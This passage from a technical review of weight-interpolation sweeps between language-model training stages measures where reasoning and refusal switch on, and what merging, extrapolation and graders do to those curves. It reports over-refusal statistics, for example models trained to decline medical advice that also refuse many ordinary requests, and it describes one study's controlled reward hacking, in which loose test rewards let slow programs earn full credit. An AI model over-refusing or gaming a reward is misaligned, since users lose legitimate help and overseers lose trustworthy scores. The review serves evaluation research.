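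Switch points differ between models. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model in the same family, the marker appeared in 1.5% of AIME answers at λ = 0.55, 48.1% at 0.6 and 100% at 0.8. Instruction following dipped less in this model, from 83.4% to 78.8%. For a pair of 8-billion-parameter Llama models, the researchers place the transition between 0.4 and 0.8.

Qwen's developers post-trained the Instruct and Thinking models as separate specialists, so neither endpoint of these sweeps came before the other in training. By Wu and colleagues' measure of the difference between two sets of weights, the two models are 0.027 apart, while the base model is 0.056 from one and 0.064 from the other. The sweep therefore shows where one style of answering changes to another, which may have little to do with where reasoning would appear on a path from the base model. The researchers tested one mixture of the base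 and Thinking models, at λ = 0.8. The marker appeared in every AIME answer, but accuracy was 67.7%, compared with 80.5% for the Instruct and Thinking mixture.

### Where in the network the switch lies

Wu and colleagues also mixed only some of the 36 layers at λ = 0.8 and left the others as in the Instruct model:

| Layers mixed | AIME answers with marker (%) | AIME accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.0 | 42.5 |
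| Middle third | 10.6 | 54.7 |
| Last third | 31.2 | 51.4 |
| First two thirds | 48.1 | 59.1 |
| Last two thirds | 100.0 | 69.5 |
| All | 99.95 | 80.5 |

Mixing only the middle third of the layers produces the marker in 10.6% of answers, mixing only the last third produces it in 31.2%, and mixing both produces it in all answers. Simple addition of margins gives the same pattern, so cooperation between layers isn't needed to explain it. On the scale fitted above, the Instruct model starts about 12 units below the threshold. The middle third raises the margin by 10.7 units and the last third by 11.5, so each alone falls just short for most answers, but together they clear the threshold. The first third adds about 1 unit. The agreement is rough, because the three contributions sum to 23 units while the whole-model fit implies 19.5 at λ = 0.8. The starting value is also a long extrapolation from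 rates near the threshold.

A part of the model that has no effect on its own may still contribute much of the combined effect, so testing each layer separately can miss a behaviour that depends on many layers.

In another test at λ = 0.8, Wu and colleagues left one type of module at its Instruct weights throughout the network. Without the feed-forward update, the marker appeared in 0.7% of answers. Without the attention update, it still appeared in 99.9%, but accuracy fell from 80.5% to 71.5%. They conclude that feed-forward modules make the model think in steps and that attention provides the knowledge to think correctly. Two mixtures are limited evidence for this, especially as feed-forward modules hold most of the weights in models of this kind, so their part of the update may be larger.

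### Refusal does not start at zero

Base models often refuse some harmful requests before any safety training. Their pretraining text includes examples of people, and in recent years chatbots, declining to help. Some developers also filter unsafe text out of that data. Some apparent refusals reflect a lack of ability, as when a base model replies that it doesn't know how to do something. A grader that searches for apologetic phrases will count these replies as refusals.

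The starting rate also depends on the topic, even for a model that has already had instruction tuning. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, began with the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 4B. Before their edits, it refused 64.6% of requests for hate speech, 34.8% of requests for help with planning crimes and 1.0% of requests for legal opinions. (The "harmful" requests in this study are those that a deployer might want refused, including requests for legal or medical advice.)

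When the refusal rate starts above 50%, as it does for hate speech here, a rising curve has no switch point. It still has a half-maximal λ, but that value describes only where the added refusals appear. Pooling topics makes this worse because, if half of the test prompts concern hate speech and half concern legal advice, the pooled rate can cross 50% at a λ where neither topic's rate is changing much.

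### Harmful and harmless prompts need separate curves

The balanced score from *SLIM*, described in the section on setting up a sweep, averages the refusal rate on harmful prompts with the rate of answering harmless ones. It can reverse a ranking based on harmful prompts alone. In *SLIM*'s comparison of Gemma mixtures, those from one selection method refused 66.6% of harmful prompts and 19.3% of harmless ones, for a balanced score of 73.6. Another method's mixture refused fewer harmful prompts (53.3%) but also fewer harmless ones (4.0%), and scored higher, at 74.6.

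The refusal rate also depends on which harmless prompts are used. About half of the 940 in that test are adversarial, which makes them harder to recognise as harmless. The Llama mixture chosen by the *SLIM* method refused 21.5% of the adversarial prompts and 11.5% of the plain ones.

If harmful prompts have μ = −4 and harmless ones μ = −7, with b = 8 and σ = 1 for both, the margin formula predicts that refusals switch on at λ = 0.5 for harmful prompts and 0.875 for harmless ones. The balanced score peaks midway, at about λ = 0.69, where the mixture refuses 93% of harmful prompts and 7% of harmless ones. At λ = 1, the model refuses nearly all harmful prompts but also 84% of harmless ones, and the score falls to 58. Testing only this finished model would miss the wide range of λ in which the mixtures distinguish well between harmful and harmless prompts.

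In this example, the update never changes which prompts are closer to refusal. It pushes all of them equally, and λ only moves the cut-off. Training that really teaches the difference would push harmful prompts harder. To tell the two apart, a tester can compute the separation

d = Φ⁻¹(R_harmful) − Φ⁻¹(R_harmless)

at each λ. Signal detection theory, which studies how observers distinguish signals from noise, uses the same quantity to measure sensitivity independently of how readily the observer says yes. In the example, d stays at 3 throughout. A rising d means that the model is getting better at distinguishing the two kinds of prompt, and a flat one means that it is only becoming more cautious.

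### A sweep of a refusal update

Kasliwal and colleagues varied the strength of a refusal update on the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B. For each of five topics, they fine-tuned two copies of the model on 700 requests, one copy to begin its replies with a refusal and the other to begin by complying. They then added the difference between the two copies to the original model at several strengths. These are the refusal rates for two of the topics, in percent, with the separation d calculated from them:

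| Strength | Health: harmful | Health: harmless | Health: d | Crime: harmful | Crime: harmless | Crime: d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 34.8 | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 13.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 59.4 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| 1.0 | 47.2 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 83.6 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 1.5 | 89.0 | 40.2 | 1.5 | 96.0 | 7.8 | 3.2 |
| 2.0 | 99.0 | 89.2 | 1.1 | 99.2 | 42.0 | 2.6 |
| 2.5 | 99.8 | 96.8 | 1.0 | not run | not run | |

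"Health" refers to the requests the update was trained on. The harmless prompts are the same 500 ordinary instructions for every topic, and they can be on any subject. At strength 1.5, a model trained to decline requests for medical advice also declines two in five ordinary requests.

Kasliwal and colleagues describe the rise from 4.2% to 40.2% between strengths 1.0 and 1.5 as a cliff. However, the harmless prompts move by 1.5σ in that step and by 1.5σ again in the next, so the curve has no break there. It looks like a cliff because a steady shift moves the densest part of the distribution of prompts across the threshold. The first two steps were smaller, at 0.1σ and 0.8σ, which suggests that the shift grew at first. That evidence is weak, since a rate of 0.4% means two prompts out of 500.

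The separation rises and then falls for both topics. Up to a strength of 1.0 or 1.5, the update makes the model more selective about what it refuses, and beyond that it mostly makes the model refuse more of everything. The other three topics follow the same pattern. For health, refusals of harmful requests reach 50% at a strength of about 1.03 and refusals of harmless ones at about 1.58, so over-refusal is partly separable from appropriate refusal even for this difficult topic.

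The full sweep also changes how the study's main comparison looks. Kasliwal and colleagues propose restricting the update to a "circuit", a small set of feed-forward channels that an attribution method links to refusal. Their comparison table for this model lists the unrestricted update at strength 1.5. With updates trained on sexual content, the model refuses 32.2% of harmless prompts under that setting, but only 3.2% of harmless and 74.2% of harmful prompts under the circuit-restricted update. With the unrestricted update at strength 1.0, however, it refuses 3.6% of harmless and 83.0% of harmful prompts, which is arguably better. For crime, the restricted update is slightly ahead, with a separation of 3.2 against 3.0.

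The case for restricting the update to the circuit is stronger on Llama 3.1 8B. With the circuit-restricted update for crime, the model refused 83.6% of harmful prompts and 2.6% of harmless ones. After an update to the same type of module without the circuit, it refused 86.0% of harmful prompts and 15.4% of harmless ones. Each result comes from a single training run.

The update in this study is the difference between two fine-tuned copies, so the model at strength 1.0 is not the end of any training stage, and strength is not the same as λ. But the researchers also trained versions of the model on refusals alone, and each of these is the end of a training stage that starts from the original model. The version trained on health requests refused 99.4% of harmful prompts and 83.4% of harmless ones. Kasliwal and colleagues treat these versions as unusable and note that they have no adjustable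 strength. Interpolating between their weights and the original model's would provide one, and would give a true sweep across refusal training. The toy example above shows why the interpolated models need not share the finished model's 83.4% refusal rate on harmless prompts.

### More of the safety update can mean less refusal

The margin formula assumes that each extra part of the update pushes towards refusal. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) tested a similar assumption by copying parts of a safety-trained model into its less safe counterpart. Their main pair was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and RealSafe-R1-7B, which was safety-trained on about 15,000 examples. This amounts to a sweep in which each part of the model has its own λ, set to either 0 or 1.

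The researchers kept only harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered. The two endpoints therefore refuse 100% and 0% of the test prompts, and the counts below don't measure refusal rates on ordinary harmful requests. On 100 filtered prompts, copying all the feed-forward weights produced 61 refusals, and copying all the attention weights produced 8. The feed-forward copy also refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts, which had gone through a similar filter.

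Zong and colleagues then split the feed-forward weights into seven blocks of four layers and added them one at a time, always choosing the block that gave the most refusals. On the 100 prompts, refusals rose from 13 with one block to 64 with six, then fell to 61 with the seventh. On a smaller set of 30, they rose from 7 to 24 and then fell to 19. The six-block model also wrongly refused fewer harmless prompts, 9 of 30 compared with 11 for the model with all seven blocks. Refusals dropped at some point in five of the six searches, which covered two pairs of models and three sets of prompts.

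Chance could account for some of these drops. Even if only three prompts changed, the fall from 64 to 61 has a standard error of 1.7 prompts. The search also tends to select lucky results at every step except the last, when only one block is left to add. The fall from 24 to 19 is harder to explain by chance, as is one from 8 to 4 in the other pair of models. If such interactions are real, a refusal curve may rise, dip and rise again, possibly crossing 50% more than once. Reporting every crossing is safer than fitting an S-curve and quoting its midpoint.

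The evidence conflicts on where refusal is located in the network. Zong and colleagues found that the block covering layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, but its lead was small, with 13 refusals on the 100 prompts against 11 for the runner-up. In one search, no single block produced any refusals, so a tie-break decided the result. Kasliwal and colleagues found that their refusal circuit for Llama 3.1 8B was concentrated in layers 1 to 6 and the final layer, with the middle layers largely outside it.

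Copying a block tests whether its update can produce refusals in a model that lacks them, while the attribution method estimates which channels matter in a model that already refuses some requests. Safety training might alter the middle layers, with the resulting refusals also depending on what the early and late layers already did. Sweeping λ separately for each block of one model would test this directly.

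### Adding safety by merging

In *Merge to Learn*, Morrison, Smith and colleagues (2024) provide some of the clearest evidence that refusal can be separated from over-refusal. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on general instruction data with most refusals removed, and separately fine-tuned the same base model on 66,000 pairs of harmful prompts and refusals. They then added the safety model's update vector to the general model with a weight of about 0.24, the ratio of the sizes of the two datasets.

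The merged model's safety score, an average over three tests, was 89.3, up from 50.3. It still answered 90.0% of the harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, down from 99.2%, and its general abilities did not fall. A quarter of the safety update therefore produced most of the possible gain in safety.

The researchers also combined updates for safety, coding and scientific reading, and compared the result with two ways of training on all three:

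| Method | Safety score | Harmless look-alikes answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| General model | 50.3 | 99.2 |
| Further fine-tuning | 99.8 | 16.0 |
| Retraining on all the data together | 95.0 | 37.2 |
| Merging | 84.0 | 93.2 |

The model given further fine-tuning had an almost perfect safety score but refused 84% of the harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. The merged model scored 16 points lower on safety but avoided most of that over-refusal. This doesn't show that merging is better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones at every level of safety, because the comparison is between one mild intervention and two full-strength ones. Part of merging's advantage could come from stopping earlier on the same trade-off curve between safety and over-refusal.

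In another experiment, Morrison and colleagues continued training the general model on the safety data, then ran an interpolation sweep between the models before and after this training. These mixtures also reached high safety scores, but they lost more general ability and over-refused more than models made by adding the separately trained update. The results therefore depended on how the update was trained as well as how much of it was added. The researchers suggest that continued training did more damage because the safety data was so unlike the general data. In a related test with scientific reading, including an equal amount of general data in the later training greatly reduced the damage.

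Morrison and colleagues present that sweep as a trade-off between scores and do not list refusal rates by λ. Kasliwal and colleagues list refusal rates for both harmful and harmless prompts, but along a different path, and Zong and colleagues copy whole blocks. Hu and colleagues sweep from base to instruct models, but they measure toxic text, which a model can avoid without refusing. None of these studies provides refusal curves for both kinds of prompt from a base model to its instruct version.

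The checkpoints for such a sweep exist. Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct had its highest safety score after SFT, so its refusals probably switch on between the base model and the SFT checkpoint. A sweep across that stage alone, with about 500 prompts of each kind, would locate both switch points. A second sweep, from SFT to DPO, could test whether the small drop in the safety score comes from fewer refusals of harmful requests or from another part of the score.

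## Comparing training methods and going past the trained model

The mixing formula also works for values of λ above 1. At λ = 1.5, for example, the model contains the whole update and half as much again:

θ(1.5) = θ_after + 0.5 (θ_after − θ_before)

Going past the trained model in this way is called extrapolation. It can show where training stopped relative to the best point on the line. Training stopped short of that point if a score is still rising as λ passes 1, and went past it if the score peaked at λ = 0.6.

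In the simple geometry from the second section, the later model is optimal for its own objective, so no score can peak beyond λ = 1. A real peak beyond 1 means that moving further in the same direction would still have improved the score. More training might not have reached that peak, since training rarely continues in a straight line.

### Extrapolating preference training

In *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) extrapolated from SFT checkpoints past the DPO or RLHF models trained from them. They applied this method, ExPO, to twelve open models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they tried λ from 1.1 to 1.5 and kept the value that produced the answers a separate reward model scored highest.

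All twelve models improved on AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench. The average win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 4.4 points, or 2.1 after correcting for the GPT-4 judge's bias toward long answers, so about half of the gain seems to come from length. The 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 had the largest corrected gain, from 21.2% to 25.7%.

The proposed explanation is that preference training usually penalises distance from the starting model, so it stops while the reward is still rising. To see how the training settings matter, the researchers ran DPO on different shares of one preference dataset, always from the same SFT model, which had a corrected win rate of 8.7%:

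| Share of data used | After DPO (%) | After extrapolation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1 | 14.7 |
| 10% | 10.4 | 16.3 |
| 20% | 12.9 | 21.3 |
| 40% | 14.6 | 16.6 |
| 100% | 17.3 | 20.2 |

A model trained on a fifth of the data and then extrapolated beat the model trained on all of it. Raising the learning rate or making more passes over that fifth improved the DPO model's reward but made the best extrapolated model worse. How much a model can improve beyond λ = 1 therefore depends partly on how hard it was trained.

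Extrapolation also amplifies any shortcuts in the update. The preferred answers in the dataset averaged 319 tokens and the rejected ones 277, so a model can learn that longer is better. For the model trained on 40% of the data, even a small extrapolation made answers much longer, with no lasting gain in reward.

The method failed on other pairs of models. Extrapolating from a Mistral base model through its instruct version lowered the reward, and the weight difference between two separately trained SFT or RLHF models gave no useful direction either. Zheng and colleagues suggest that SFT does not optimise for human preference, so more of it may not help.

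### SFT and reinforcement learning on the same problems

In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared sweeps across training methods. They trained five Qwen base models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on the same 50,000 mathematics problems, once with SFT on worked solutions and once with RLVR. They also used on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and learns from a teacher's probabilities for each token. The teacher was the finished SFT or RLVR model, and the student started from the base model.

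This table gives the changes from the base model at λ = 1, in percentage points, for four of the five models. The mathematics score averages five tests. The general score averages seven, including tests of common sense, factual knowledge and instruction following.

| Model | SFT: mathematics | SFT: general | RLVR: mathematics | RLVR: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −2.4 | −1.0 | +5.2 | +1.0 |
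| Qwen2.5 7B | +9.8 | −4.5 | +6.5 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | +14.9 | −2.9 | +10.0 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | +16.0 | −2.8 | +14.1 | +0.8 |

The researchers then tested each method at λ = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2. They called a value of λ a sweet spot if it gave higher averages on both measures than λ = 1, and looked for sweet spots only where training had improved mathematics. The sweet spots were below 1 for SFT and the students of SFT teachers, and above 1 for RLVR and the students of RLVR teachers. General ability stayed near the base model's level even past λ = 1 in the RLVR sweeps, but fell faster in the SFT sweeps. Extrapolating too far often reduced mathematics scores as well.

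Xu and colleagues caution that the learning rate and the progress of training can also move the sweet spots, so their positions alone don't show that SFT overshoots and RLVR stops short. For example, suppose the best model lies 10 units from the base model in a fixed direction. A run that stops after 8 units has its peak at λ = 1.25, and one that stops after 12.5 units has it at λ = 0.8, even though both used the same method.

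The learning rate for SFT was ten times that for RLVR, which could explain why their sweet spots differed. The distilled students provide a partial control because they all trained at the lower rate, for the same number of steps, and on their own answers. Their sweet spots still depended on how the teacher had been trained, so the learning rate can't be the whole explanation, although it may have affected what the teachers passed on.

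Some of the sweet spots above λ = 1 could also be due to chance. Treating the test questions as random samples gives the general average a standard error of about 0.9 points. Comparing the same questions at each λ would reduce this error, but RLVR changed the average by only about a point or less. Chance is especially hard to rule out because the definition sets no minimum improvement and each sweep used one training run. The losses from SFT in the larger models are easier to distinguish from noise.

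*PEFT-Arena*, a study from earlier in the year, provides more evidence that SFT overshoots. Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics with SFT and found that the final model was often past the best trade-off between mathematics and general performance. One of their methods, orthogonal fine-tuning, rotates the weight matrices instead of adding to them, so the strength of the rotation plays the role of λ. The finished model scored 46.9 on mathematics and 44.4 on general tests. Reducing the rotation strength to 0.4 raised these scores to 48.1 and 47.5.

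Checkpoints saved during SFT followed a curve with a different shape from that of the mixtures, and Huang and colleagues conclude that stopping SFT early cannot reach the best trade-off. A peak below λ = 1 therefore doesn't mean that the developer should have trained for less time.

RLVR can also overshoot on some measures. Extending RLVR of the full model from 200 to 500 steps raised accuracy on a single attempt from 47.6% to 48.9%, but lowered the chance of at least one correct answer in 64 attempts from 78.6% to 73.6%. Interpolation partly reversed such losses.

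### Extrapolating a released instruct model

Hu and colleagues extrapolated from the base version of Gemma 3 12B through its instruct version, so their update vector covers all of post-training. Every score fell:

| λ | IFEval | MATH | BBH | MMLU-Pro | MMLU-Pro ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 63.3 | 39.8 | 0.533 |
| 1.1 | 75.4 | 55.1 | 62.8 | 38.4 | 0.548 |
| 1.2 | 71.4 | 52.8 | 61.7 | 36.7 | 0.565 |
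| 1.5 | 58.8 | 33.9 | 57.2 | 29.5 | 0.608 |
| 1.8 | 32.5 | 2.4 | 43.6 | 17.8 | 0.670 |
| 2.0 | 10.4 | 0.6 | 31.7 | 11.6 | 0.672 |

At λ = 2, the model solves almost none of the mathematics problems, and its MMLU-Pro score is close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten options.

Whether post-training went too far depends on the test. Instruction following and BBH scores peaked at λ = 1, the trained model, and the mathematics score there was within 0.1 points of its peak. For these tests, training stopped at about the right point, at least along the interpolation line. The MMLU-Pro score peaked much earlier, at λ = 0.4.

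On MMLU-Pro, the decline beyond λ = 1, which Hu and colleagues describe as a cliff, looks more like the continuation of a fall that began at the peak. The parabola fitted to the scores between λ = 0 and 1 in the section on capability loss predicts 29.6 at λ = 1.5, almost exactly the measured score. It stays within 0.9 points of the measured scores up to λ = 1.6, after which they fall faster than it predicts. "Cliff" describes the mathematics score better, since it is nearly flat from λ = 0.9 to 1 and loses more than 50 points by λ = 1.8.

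These results don't contradict the gains from extrapolating DPO or RLVR. The Gemma update turns a text predictor into a complete assistant, while the RLVR update in *OPDArena* comes from one pass over 50,000 problems. Doubling the Gemma update probably changes the model much more than doubling the RLVR update. The failure with Mistral's base and instruct models also suggests that extrapolation is safer across a short, late stage than across all of post-training.

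### Extrapolating between two rewards

Extrapolation can also start from two models trained for different goals. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to solve programming problems. Runs with the same model size and setting (reasoning alone, using tools or working in a terminal) started from the same SFT checkpoint. The loosest reward only required a program to pass tests with small inputs, so slow programs could earn full reward, while the strictest required it to pass every test. The researchers treated slow programs that pass small tests as a controlled form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a gap between the reward and the intended goal.

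The loosely trained model is at λ = 0 and the strictly trained one is at λ = 1. Raising λ produced fewer programs that ran out of time or memory and more that gave wrong answers, and this trend continued outside the endpoints. The 32-billion-parameter model using tools solved a nearly constant share of hard problems from λ = −0.5 to 1.5. Outside that range, the share fell because the model more often used up its token limit without producing a valid answer. The stable range was narrower for a 7-billion-parameter model.

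At λ = 2, correct programs ran 1.14 times as fast as the strictly trained model's on problems both models solved (95% interval 1.04 to 1.27). Extrapolation therefore strengthened the intended behaviour beyond what training reached, but also led to more wrong answers.

This sweep is between siblings, which probably helps explain its wide stable range. The changes siblings share stay at full strength at every λ, so extrapolation would exaggerate the difference between the two rewards without doubling the programming skill both models learned.

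Although the average score stayed flat, the set of hard problems the models solved changed with λ. They solved 24.4% of these problems at every λ, 28.5% at none, and the remaining 47.2% at only some values. A constant score across a sweep is therefore weak evidence that the model's abilities are constant.

Extrapolation worked less well in a second experiment, in which one endpoint was trained to succeed on a single attempt and the other to succeed at least once in eight. Interpolation moved smoothly between the two strengths, but extrapolation added little, and the models at λ = −0.5 and 1.5 did worse on both measures. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues conclude that a direction can be less useful for extrapolation than for interpolation. They say the closest precedents are ExPO and AlphaRL, a 2026 method that extrapolates from early to late checkpoints of reinforcement learning.

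They also looked for the layers responsible for the change in behaviour. The squared difference in weights between the endpoints was nearly uniform across the 64 layers, except in the first two, where it was smaller. But swapping the first and last quarters of the layers between the models had almost no effect. Swapping the middle half reproduced the whole shift between slow and wrong programs, and eight layers in the centre accounted for about half of it. About half of the distance between the models in weight space therefore contributed little to the change in behaviour.

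### Putting different sweeps on one scale

At λ = 0.5, each model has half of its own update applied, and that update might come from a brief DPO run for one model and a long post-training programme for another. To compare switch points or peaks across models, a tester needs a scale that means the same thing for all of them.

The simplest candidate is distance in weight space, λ‖δ‖, perhaps divided by the length of the original weights. It is easy to compute and requires no prompts, but it counts every weight equally, including those in layers that hardly affect the behaviour. It can also differ greatly between models that behave alike. For Qwen2.5 7B, the student that Xu and colleagues trained from an RLVR teacher ended up 94% as far from the teacher's weights as the base model had been, even though its predictions on mathematics had closed 99% of the gap between the base model and the teacher.

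Divergence of outputs is closer to what a user would notice. Xu and colleagues gave the base and trained models the same text and compared their probabilities for the next token. Their measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the predictions are identical and about 0.69 when they don't overlap at all. For a small update it grows with the square of λ:

D(λ) ≈ (λ²/8) δᵀFδ

Here δ is the update vector, and F is the Fisher information matrix, which records how sensitive the predictions are to changes in the weights. Doubling a small λ therefore roughly quadruples the divergence. To give one sweep the divergence that another has at λ = 1, a tester would set

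λ = √(D_other / D_own)

where both divergences are measured at λ = 1.

For Qwen3 8B, the divergence on mathematics was 0.0692 after SFT and 0.0346 after RLVR. By this formula, SFT at λ = 0.71 matches RLVR at λ = 1. A peak at λ = 0.85 for SFT would therefore have the same divergence as a peak at λ = 1.2 for RLVR, even though only the RLVR peak is past the trained model. Part of the contrast between the two methods could come from this difference in scale.

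Matching the divergence on general tests gives a different answer. That divergence was 0.0295 after SFT and 0.0023 after RLVR, so SFT would have to be scaled down to λ = 0.28. No single rescaling makes the two updates equivalent, so the methods differ in more than the size of the step. The ratio of general to mathematical divergence, which hardly depends on λ when updates are small, was 0.43 for SFT and 0.07 for RLVR. By this measure, SFT disturbed unrelated predictions about six times as much as RLVR did for the same change on mathematics.

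These conversions are rough because the formula holds only for small updates, so measuring the divergence at every λ is safer. The choice of text also matters. Xu and colleagues used continuations written by the base model and an RLVR model, and text written by the SFT model might have given different values.

The third option is to match the reward or target score gained, then compare what each method lost. On Qwen3 8B, SFT gained 16.0 points in mathematics and RLVR gained 14.1. If SFT's benefit levels off and its damage grows as λ², as in the simple geometry, SFT would match RLVR's gain at about λ = 0.65. It would then lose about 1.2 points of general ability instead of 2.8, while RLVR gained 0.8. The gap in general ability between the methods would shrink from 3.6 points to 2.0. A real comparison would use the measured SFT sweep instead of this assumed curve.

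For judging an alignment tax, matching the gain is the most useful of the three because it shows how much general ability each method loses for the same improvement in the target score. Plotting general ability against the target score makes this comparison for every mixture at once, without using λ. Matching the gain works poorly when a higher target score may not reflect a real improvement. Two models with equal scores from a reward model may differ in how much of the score comes from longer answers, as the ExPO experiments showed. For refusal, the target score would also need to account for responses to harmless requests.

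## How the curves mislead

Some features of a sweep's curve come from the straight-line path through weight space, the scoring rule or the tester's choices, but can be mistaken for effects of alignment training.

### Path shape and the ease of training

The oldest of these misreadings comes from work on small image networks. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues found that the loss fell steadily along a straight line from a network's random starting weights to its trained weights. Lucas, Bae and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, call this steady fall monotonic linear interpolation and quote the 2014 conclusion that the tasks "are relatively easy to optimize".

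Lucas and colleagues found that the loss fell steadily along the line in most of the settings they tried, but it often rose somewhere along the way when they used large learning rates or Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. These networks still trained without much difficulty. The researchers also drew lines to the same trained weights from unrelated random starting points. If the loss fell steadily from the real starting point, it did so from the unrelated ones too. Training never passed through those points, so the steady fall can't be a record of how training went.

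They also proved that a squared-error loss must keep falling along the whole interpolation path if the network's outputs change direction by less than 90 degrees in total as they move. A short fine-tuning update tends to move the outputs in a nearly straight line, so a sweep between training stages should by default show a smoothly falling loss.

Vlaar and Frankle tested the link between path shape and training success directly in *What can linear interpolation of neural network loss landscapes tell us?* They changed the training of a small image classifier, ResNet-18, in one respect at a time. These are some of the results (a "barrier" here is any stretch where the loss rises, a stricter definition than the loss barrier used for sweeps):

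| Change to training | Loss along the line | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from pretrained weights | No barrier | Better |
| Fixed learning rate of 0.01 | Plateau | Better |
| Other fixed learning rates | No barrier | Worse |
| More weight decay | Plateau | Worse |

Both more accurate and less accurate networks can produce curves with or without a barrier. Vlaar and Frankle also found that the distance between the starting and trained weights did not reliably predict a barrier, although Lucas and colleagues had found that networks whose weights moved further were more likely to have one.

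In another experiment, researchers took the weights at the top of a barrier, where the loss was higher than at random initialization, and trained from there. The network learned faster and ended up more accurate than one trained from scratch. A mixture that performs badly can therefore still be a good starting point for training, and a dip in performance during an interpolation sweep doesn't mean that training had to overcome an obstacle.

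### A plateau caused by bias terms

In larger image networks, the error often stays at the level of guessing for most of the line from the initial weights to the trained ones and falls only near the end. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation*, traced this plateau to the biases of the last layer, which are constants added to each class's score whatever the input. The plateau therefore does not necessarily mean that the network needs nearly all of its training before it can do anything.

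Suppose that a network has r layers, starts with very small weights and has no biases at first. At λ, the weights in each layer are about λ times their final size. The part of the score that depends on the input passes through all r layers, so it shrinks to λʳ of its final value, while the bias shrinks only to λ. The score for class i is then roughly

score_i(λ) ≈ λʳ s_i + λ b_i

where s_i is the final input-dependent part and b_i the final bias. Say that the right class ends up ahead by 5 on the first part and behind by 1 on the second. It wins only when λʳ⁻¹ is greater than 1/5, which happens at λ = 0.58 with four layers and at 0.84 with ten. Before that point, the network gives every input the label with the largest bias. The switch moves with the depth of the network, although the final scores are the same.

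Wang and colleagues also explain why biases differ even when all classes are equally common. In their simplified model, the bias for a class starts to fall once the network has learned that class, so the class it learns last ends up with the largest bias. In real image networks, training without biases shortened or removed the plateau in the error, as did a mixing rule that shrinks the biases as fast as the rest of the score.

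This mechanism should matter much less between two stages of a language model, because the earlier model's weights are not close to zero. If training raises one weight in each of ten layers from 1 to 1.05, their product completes 45% of its total change by λ = 0.5. If the weights start at zero instead, it completes only 0.1%. Vlaar and Frankle's results are consistent with this. Loss fell steadily along lines from pretrained weights, but plateaued along lines to the same endpoint from new random weights.

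Interpolation curves can still mislead when applied to fine-tuning. A flat stretch may mean that a mixture of the two models' weights gives the same default answer to every question, which counting how often it gives each answer would reveal. Only checkpoints saved during a training stage can show when an ability appeared.

### Thresholds made by the metric

An exact-match score gives credit only if the whole answer is right. Suppose that an answer has ten tokens and that the chance of getting each one right rises in a straight line from 50% at λ = 0 to 99% at λ = 1. If the tokens are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is that number to the tenth power:

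| λ | Each token right (%) | Whole answer right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 74.5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 89 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 94 | 54 |
| 1 | 99 | 90 |

More than half of the improvement seems to occur in the last fifth of the sweep, though the model improves at a constant rate.

Researchers have debated the same effect in increasingly large models. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many abilities seem to appear suddenly because they are measured with all-or-nothing metrics. Du and colleagues replied in 2024 that some abilities stay at chance level until the pretraining loss falls below a threshold, even when the metric is continuous. The choice of metric can therefore produce some thresholds but does not explain all of them.

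Pass marks can also make a gradual change look like a jump. Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* lists two strict scores for IFEval, one for single instructions and one for whole prompts. A prompt passes only if the answer obeys every instruction in it. For a prompt with three instructions, raising the success rate on each from 60% to 90% raises the pass rate from 22% to 73%. The documentation also notes that answers to the MATH problems must follow a specific format. A mixture that solves a problem but writes the answer differently gets no credit, so a jump in the MATH score may reflect better formatting rather than better mathematics. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, adds another cut-off, as the refusal margins showed.

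A metric can also make a change appear too early on the curve. In a network with very small starting weights and no biases, interpolating the weights scales all the class scores by the same factor, so the top label hardly changes along most of the path. The error reaches its final value almost immediately, while the loss keeps falling until the end.

To check a suspected threshold, researchers can score the same mixtures with a graded measure, such as the probability of the right answer or the share of instructions obeyed. If only the all-or-nothing score jumps, the threshold comes from the metric. That threshold can still matter in practice, since a program with one wrong character may not run.

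### Broken mixtures that look safe

A mixture that can no longer write coherent text doesn't give useful instructions for building a weapon, and a grader may count this as safe behaviour. Suppose that, at λ = 0.5, a mixture refuses 20% of harmful requests, complies with 50% and produces nonsense for the other 30%. A grader that counts everything except compliance as refusal reports a refusal rate of 50%, which puts the switch point at λ = 0.5. A grader that searches for phrases such as "I can't help" reports 20% for the same outputs, which puts the switch point at a different λ.

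Harmless requests help to expose a grader that counts nonsense as refusal. If the interpolated model also answers 30% of these requests with nonsense at a given λ, the grader will report a surge in over-refusal there. The false refusals should disappear at both ends of the sweep, where the models are intact. A third category for incoherent or unfinished answers removes the ambiguity, provided that the tester reports its size at each λ instead of dropping those answers.

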